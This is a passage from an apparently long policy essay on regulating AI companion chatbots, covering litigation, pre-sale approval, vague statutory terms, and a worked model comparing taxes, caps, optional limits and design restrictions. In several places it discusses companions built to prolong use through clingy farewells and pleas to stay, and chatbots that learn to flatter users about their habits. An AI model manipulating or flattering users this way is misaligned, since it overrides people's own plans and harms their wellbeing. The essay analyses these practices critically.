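| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative interfaces, and addictive features without an off switch | Yes | Proposed |

### Lawsuits over design

Courts can indirectly restrict what a company optimises a companion for by making the company pay for the resulting harm. In TechRadar's interview *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’*, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that courts may need to treat emotional dependency as a product defect. A company that designed a companion to be hard to leave would then be liable for the dependency, as a carmaker is for a faulty brake.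 She also argues for using broad legal doctrines that judges can adapt to new technology faster than legislators can write rules.

Her argument has some support in the courts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide, a federal judge issued a pretrial ruling allowing claims that treated the companion app as a product. Character.AI and Google settled several suits in January 2026, including *Garcia*, according to AlgeriaTech, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about addictive design brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. That verdict is an imperfect guide to companions, which have no endless feed.

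Ordinary overuse is harder to bring to court because each person loses so little. A year's overuse would cost the average user about $80 at the 22 cents a day estimated for social media, and no lawyer would sue over that amount. A million users would together lose $80 million, but they would have to show a common injury, and Ruth has no such injury.

Gordon-Tapiero mentions another doctrine, unjust enrichment, which lets a court take away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. This suits an internality better because a court could start from what the company earned by prolonging conversations. Carnovale and Ramirez's proposed levy rests on the same idea. The court would still need the company's own test results to work out how much of the profit came from unwanted hours rather than welcome ones.

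State governments can also sue on behalf of people who would never do so themselves. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. A state can demand changes to the product as part of a settlement, and those changes would protect users who had never heard of the case.

### Approval before sale

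Unlike drug makers, chatbot makers do not have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes requiring approval before sale and creating a power to recall companions already on the market. It argues that what legislators call bans on companions for children are really recalls, because a company could redesign the product and bring it back. A government would seldom need to order a recall, since the threat alone would encourage companies to test carefully.

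Brookings also argues that no company can make its companion safer on its own, because it would lose users to rivals that compete for engagement. This agrees with Ichihashi and Kim's finding that companies can all earn more if they all limit costly addictive features. An approval rule would make every company limit these features at once.

But approval suits drugs better than chatbots. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas a company can change a companion's instructions overnight. If each change needed a month-long trial, companies would leave known faults in place while they waited. If small changes were exempt, a company could gradually make a companion clingy, as in the example of 20 versions. A recall would also take companions away from people attached to them, some of whom would grieve as Replika's users did in 2023.

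Goutbeek suggests a lighter model based on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe and publishes star ratings. Independent testers would rate companions' design, and the results would inform customers and help regulators enforce existing law. A rating would be most useful to people choosing their first companion. It would help Adam less, because he might still open the app at eleven after seeing a one-star rating.

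European medical law may be the first obstacle to testing companions. Goutbeek warns that the chatbots would be classified as medical devices if researchers studied their harms in clinical settings, which prevents researchers from collecting the evidence regulators need. A legislator could remove this obstacle without deciding anything else about companions.

### Are the terms too vague to enforce?

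Patrick Grady of the think tank ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". He says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, and that a rule against "excessive" use could cover books and television. His colleague Ambrose also tells policymakers not to perpetuate an addiction narrative or scapegoat sycophancy.

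Grady is right that the word "excessive" needs a standard. The concept of an internality provides one: use is excessive if the same person would have chosen less in advance. Applying it requires no diagnosis. A thriller that keeps Adam up until two can also fail that test, but its author can't watch a million readers, find the sentence that stops them from putting the book down and add it to every chapter. A companion's maker can do something close to that, so it makes more sense to ask the maker for evidence about what its design does.

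New York's wording has a different problem because it applies to outputs at any point in an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes objections from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, which asks whether a single unexpected reply could make a company liable. In the Forum's example, a chatbot says it is proud of a child for confiding in it, and the law leaves unclear whether such praise is harmless support or forbidden flattery. A company that cannot tell which replies are forbidden may make its chatbot cold towards children who need some warmth.

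A statistical standard would help with this. A regulator could set a maximum rate for clingy farewells, say one in 1,000, and test enough conversations to tell whether a company exceeded it. One odd reply would not break the law, and a company could measure its own rate before launch. Such a tolerance would be much harder to defend for content that encourages suicide.

Fraser and colleagues think precise rules also have a weakness, because each one covers a particular harm and leaves the company's power over its users intact. They favour a general duty of care, which would require companies to respond to harms that no legislator had listed. They compared the rules in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own policies, and rated OpenAI's as the best on unhealthy relationships but weak on accountability. Companies could not easily evade a duty of care by inventing a new tactic, but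 it is vaguer than anything Grady criticises, and they would learn what it required only as regulators or courts decided cases.

### Would American courts allow it?

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The Virginia decision on time limits shows that a court can accept that a product is addictive and still block the law. New York's ban on outputs framed as personal opinions looks especially vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it depends on what the chatbot expresses.

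A rule on what a chatbot is optimised for may be easier to defend than a rule on what it says. It would leave the chatbot free to express sadness or anything else, and would only forbid the company from selecting replies because they keep people talking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show as expression, but left open the case of algorithms that respond solely to how users behave. A reward model trained only on whether people send another message is close to that case. A company could reply that it also chooses a persona and tone for its characters, which looks more like writing fiction.

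States may also face federal resistance. Levy reports that President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little itself.

### What users and general assistants would lose

Restricting a chatbot's memory can remove something useful along with something risky. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts. Under New York's law, the chatbot might not be allowed to use what it knows about the allergy. Roeingh raises the case of a child who talked about suicide the night before. The KIDS Act proposal has a safety exception that should cover both children. New York's law has no such exception, but adding one would be simple.

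Affection is harder to regulate, because it may comfort one person and keep another awake. Banning companions from simulating feelings with adults would take away much of what Ruth values. She might accept a narrower rule that let her companion be affectionate during a conversation but not when she tried to leave, which is when affection is most likely to override someone's plans.

Business groups object that these laws cover far more than companions. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State argued that an early version of the bill would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The final law kept the broad wording. It exempts tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant doesn't qualify. Tech:NYC warns that companies could restrict tutoring and homework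 help as a result.

Narrowing the law to companion apps would leave out most people who use AI for company, and a design rule restricts a general assistant much less than a tax or a cap would. ChatGPT can check an essay without claiming to have missed the student, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet loses nothing if the assistant is banned from making users feel guilty for leaving. The memory clause is the exception, because a tutor that has to forget a pupil's dyslexia will teach that pupil less well.

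### What a company could maximise instead

If a company may not maximise time or attachment, it still needs some way to decide which version to launch. It could ask people later whether they were glad of the time they spent. Suppose a company scores each version by:

hours users are glad of − hours they regret

The score adds one for each hour a user is glad of and subtracts one for each hour they regret. Ruth uses the companion for three hours a day and is glad of all three, so she contributes three. Adam also uses it for three hours, but he is glad of one and regrets two, so he contributes minus one, and their combined score is two. If a new version let Adam leave at midnight, before the two hours he regrets, the combined score would rise to four. A company judged on this score would therefore benefit from the change, even though total use would fall from six hours a day to four.

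It could also gain by manipulating the answers, most easily by choosing when to ask. Users asked at the end of the evening would answer with the relief they felt then, while users asked the next morning would also take their tiredness into account. If the companion asked the question itself, some users would say yes to avoid hurting it.

Leaving out people who have quit would also favour the company. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are glad of their time on the app and 400 regret it, and half of those who regret it cancel. A survey of the remaining 800 would find that 75% were glad, compared with 60% of the original 1,000. An average can also hide serious problems among a minority of users when most are content.

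An independent body could prevent most of this by choosing a random sample from everyone who used the app in the past three months, contacting them at random times and publishing the spread of answers as well as the average. It could also ask new users how much they want to use the app, so that the company could not raise its score by changing what they want.

If the company trains the chatbot on the survey answers, the chatbot may learn to make people feel good about their use, for instance by telling them they deserved a chat after a hard day. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the answers out of training and using them only to block the launch of versions that score badly. Over many launches, this would still favour versions that flatter people about their habits, but more slowly.

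Even users who answer honestly can report only the effects they notice. The French participants enjoyed their conversations while they grew lonelier, and many would presumably have said they were glad they had spent the time. A company could score very well with users like them, so an auditor would also have to compare users' loneliness with that of similar people who had not yet been given the app.

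## Which remedy works best for which users?

The best remedy depends on how many users overuse the companion, whether they know it, and how much the others would lose. An invented example with two users puts all four remedies on the same scale. A day's use is worth, in dollars:

ax − x²/2

Here x is hours of use and a is the number of hours the person would choose in advance, which the example treats as the right amount. In the moment, temptation adds γ dollars to the appeal of each hour, so the person talks for:

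x = a + γ

The content user has a = 3 and γ = 0, and the compulsive user has a = 1 and γ = 2. Both talk for three hours a day. They resemble Ruth and Adam, but the numbers are simpler because a charge of $1 an hour cuts anyone's use by an hour a day.

A person who talks for x hours a day when a hours would be best loses (x − a)²/2 dollars a day. The content user loses nothing. The compulsive user talks for three hours when one would be best, and so loses $2 a day. One hour would be worth 50 cents to the compulsive user, but three hours are worth −$1.50, which is worse than not having the app.

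### A tax or a cap cannot tell them apart

A tax of $1 an hour cuts both users to two hours a day. Each pays $2 in tax and gets $2 back when the government returns the revenue. Each is now an hour away from their ideal and loses 50 cents, so the combined loss is $1, half what it was. A two-hour cap has the same result.

No other tax rate or cap does better, because the two users respond identically to any price or limit, and two hours is the best compromise between one and three. A more complex price schedule would not help either, because it cannot separate people who want the same amount but do different amounts of harm. Kang (2026) shows this for harm to other people in *Prices vs. Quantities*, and the same algebra applies to the hourly harm that users do to themselves and ignore.

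Now suppose the content user's ideal is two hours, and they use two. A two-hour cap doesn't affect them, and it leaves the compulsive user one hour over, for a combined loss of 50 cents. The $1 tax still leaves a combined loss of $1, because it pushes the content user down to one hour. A cap of an hour and a half would reduce the combined loss to 25 cents.

Farhi and Gabaix's general rule in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* implies that, if a dollar on the price changes use by one hour, a fixed quantity beats a tax when the variance of people's ideal amounts is smaller than the variance of the costs they ignore. With ideals of three hours and one, both variances are 1, so the tax and the cap tie. With ideals of two hours and one, the variance of the ideals falls to 0.25.

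The model also covers people who overlook part of a tax. If the compulsive user notices only half of the tax, the best rate falls to 80 cents an hour and the combined loss rises to $1.60, while the combined loss under the cap stays at $1.

Kang's results also favour caps. A regulator who knows the average harm but not who causes it, and who plans for the worst case, should set a cap. A cap is also better if the keenest users do the most harm, while a uniform tax is better if they do the least. Temptation makes companion users keener, so the heaviest users will tend to be the most tempted, which favours a cap, unless temptation is concentrated in people who would otherwise talk to a companion very little. But planning for the worst case is a cautious standard, and Kang's comparison leaves out the cost of enforcing a cap.

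### Limits that only some people set

Return to the content user whose ideal is three hours. Suppose the app offers optional limits, and a share s of compulsive users set theirs at one hour and keep to it. The content user ignores the offer. The average combined loss is then:

2(1 − s)

Limits therefore work better than the tax and the cap if more than half of compulsive users set the right limit. They can do better than any price because people set them in advance, when the two users want different things.

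A limit helps even if it is set too high. A compulsive user who sets one at two hours removes half of the overuse but three-quarters of the loss, because the last hour is the most harmful. Even if everyone who set a limit set it this high, limits would do better than the tax once two-thirds of compulsive users had one.

The real share could be above or below one half, because 89% of people set meaningful limits in the guided social media experiment but only about a quarter of online game players used voluntary limits. Neither figure measures how many compulsive users chose the right limit.

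Research on other products suggests that light measures are good value but often too small. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) compared nudges, including reminders, defaults and commitments, with price changes, using 610 studies of cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccines, electricity and water. The average electricity nudge cut use by 4.75%, as much as an 11% tax would. Nudges changed more behaviour per dollar in all five markets, but the best tax or subsidy produced a larger total benefit in every market except cigarettes, about seven times larger for electricity. Governments can change the price of all five products, but most companions have no price per hour.

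### Changing the product

Now suppose an objective restriction cuts γ from 2 to 0.5 but also makes the companion slightly less enjoyable, lowering a by d for both users. Each hour is then worth d dollars less. Compared with each person's best outcome before the rule, the combined loss is:

0.125 + 4d − d²

The 0.125 comes from the remaining half-hour of overuse. The rest is lost enjoyment, most of which falls on the content user, who loses 3d − d²/2.

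If the rule doesn't reduce users' enjoyment, it leaves a loss of 12.5 cents and is much better than the tax or the cap. It remains better than both as long as d is below about 0.23, or 23 cents an hour. That is about 15% of the $1.50 that an hour is worth to the content user on average.

The content user would object to the restriction sooner, once d passes about 17 cents, because they would then lose more than the 50 cents that the tax or cap would cost them. When d is between 17 and 23 cents, the restriction has the lower combined loss, but someone like Ruth would be better off with the tax or the cap.

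| Remedy | Content user loses | Compulsive user loses | Combined | Combined if the content user's ideal is two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1-an-hour tax, revenue returned | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Two-hour cap | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Optional limits, s = 0.5 | $0 | $1.00 on average | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Optional limits, s = 0.8 | $0 | $0.40 on average | $0.40 | $0.40 |
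| Objective restriction, d = 0 | $0 | $0.13 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Objective restriction, d = 0.1 | $0.30 | $0.22 | $0.52 | $0.42 |
| Objective restriction, d = 0.3 | $0.86 | $0.38 | $1.24 | $0.94 |
| Complete ban | $4.50 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 |

People who know they overuse a companion do best with a limit they set themselves, which removes all of their loss from overuse without making anyone else worse off. People who haven't noticed the problem don't benefit from an optional limit. They need a less tempting product or, if that isn't possible, a cap.

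### What decides the ranking

The mix of users matters most. Optional limits look much better when compulsive users are rare, and uniform rules look much worse. Suppose there are nine content users for every compulsive one, all talking for three hours. The best tax is then only 20 cents an hour and the best cap is two hours and 48 minutes, and either leaves $1.80 of the original $2 loss. Optional limits do better than both if just over one in ten compulsive users sets the right limit. The objective restriction beats the tax only if d is very small, below about six cents.

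*Digital addiction*, Allcott and colleagues' brief on the social media experiment, estimates that self-control problems add more than an hour of use a day for 32% of people, but under ten minutes for 22%. It concludes that tools people choose for themselves may suit digital addiction better than broad, uniform rules. Such a wide spread of mistakes would favour a cap over a tax under Farhi and Gabaix's rule, but only if people's ideal hours vary less than their mistakes do. Nobody appears to have measured both kinds of variation for companion users. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) finds more generally that the best policy depends on how preferences and mistakes occur together, so separate averages are not enough.

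The case for an objective restriction also depends on how much of the temptation the company creates. If design accounts for only a quarter of it, removing that quarter cuts γ from 2 to 1.5 and leaves a loss of $1.13, which is worse than the tax even if nobody loses any enjoyment. The restriction has to remove at least 30% of the temptation to beat the tax. The farewell experiments show that design can prolong conversations, but they don't show how much time it adds over a month. De Freitas predicts that a companion's pleas to stay will keep users talking longer the more attached they are. If that is right, banning the pleas would help the most attached users most.

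The lost enjoyment, d, is just as uncertain. Friendly chatbots lost most of their early lead in engagement during the month-long British trial, so some users might lose little enjoyment with a more reserved companion. But the participants had joined a study, and someone who chose a companion for its affection could lose far more.

### Which remedies to combine

Adding optional limits to an objective restriction reduces the loss slightly while the restriction works, and much more if it fails. With d at 0.1 and half of compulsive users setting the right limit, the loss is 45 cents with both and 52 cents with the restriction alone. If the company finds a way round the restriction and temptation stays at 2, the limits reduce the loss from $2.39 to $1.39.

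A generous cap could protect the most extreme users. Suppose a third person has an ideal of one hour and a temptation of 5, so they talk for six hours and lose $12.50 a day. A three-hour cap reduces that loss to $2 and doesn't affect the content user. Gao (2024), in *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, shows that a limit can help only if it is above the amount that anyone would choose while in control of themselves. But the regulator has to know that amount, and a bedridden person might sensibly talk for longer than an official would guess.

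Gao also warns that a limit can increase deliberate use. A recovering alcoholic who avoids bars might return if bartenders had to stop serving drunk customers. Similarly, someone who had deleted a companion might reinstall it because it would now cut them off. In Gao's simulation, some tighter limits led people to choose larger amounts, but they were still better off.

A tax or cap can also be gentler when some people already limit themselves. If half of compulsive users set the right limit, the best tax falls to 50 cents an hour and the combined loss to 75 cents. The best cap rises to two hours and 20 minutes and leaves a combined loss of 67 cents. It does slightly better than the tax because it doesn't affect people whose own limits are tighter, whereas the tax leads them to plan too little use.

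Adding a tax to a successful objective restriction is hardly worthwhile. Once the restriction has lowered γ to 0.5, the best tax rate is 25 cents an hour, which saves about six cents a day and might not cover the cost of collecting the tax. Combining a tax with a cap achieves no more than either alone, because the two users still respond identically.

Combining remedies can do harm. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that once a tax is at its best rate, a nudge helps only if it makes people's mistakes more alike. For example, suppose a tax of $2 an hour brings two compulsive users down to the ideal one hour. If one of them starts planning ahead with a limit, they will find even the first hour too expensive and stay off the app, losing 50 cents of benefit. No other tax rate does better for the pair.

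Even without a tax, a nudge can affect the wrong people. In the same researchers' experiment, health labels on sugary drinks reduced demand more among people who made smaller mistakes. If a break prompt led the content user to leave an hour early while the compulsive user ignored it, the combined loss would rise from $2 to $2.50. *Can't Stop* (2026) found that short-video users with low self-control benefited from an explicit pop-up but not from gradually increasing friction. It recommends that audits report results separately for such groups, since an average could hide a failure among the people who most need help.

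### What the example leaves out

The example treats each day separately. If companion use is habit-forming, an hour less today also weakens the pull tomorrow, so remedies may do more good over months than on the first day. But regular use can also improve conversations if the companion remembers more, in which case a cap would cost the content user more than 50 cents a day.

Only limits that last should count towards s. Naivety lowers s because some people never see the need for a limit and others set one but soon loosen it.

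Companies would also redesign their products. Ichihashi and Kim find that limiting time on a platform may lead companies to make it less addictive, since there is less time to win. If the two-hour cap led the company to cut γ to 0.5, the combined loss would fall from $1 to 63 cents. But *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) models a monopolist and shows that helping naive customers act consistently can, under some conditions, lead the company to exploit customers more. Suppose half of compulsive users set limits, and the company responds by raising temptation to 3 for the other half. Each user in that other half would lose $4.50 a day, and the average combined loss would be $2.25, more than with no remedy.

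Enforcement could change the ranking just as much. If the content user obeys the two-hour cap but the compulsive user spends the third hour on another app, the combined loss is $2.50. Even if both obey, identity checks that cost each of them 25 cents a day in money and lost privacy would raise the combined loss under the cap from $1 to $1.50.

Harm to others strengthens the case for a tax or a cap. If every hour the compulsive user spends on the app also costs their partner 50 cents, the best amount of use falls from one hour to half an hour. A government can account for the partner's loss when it sets a tax or a cap, but people who set their own limits may not.
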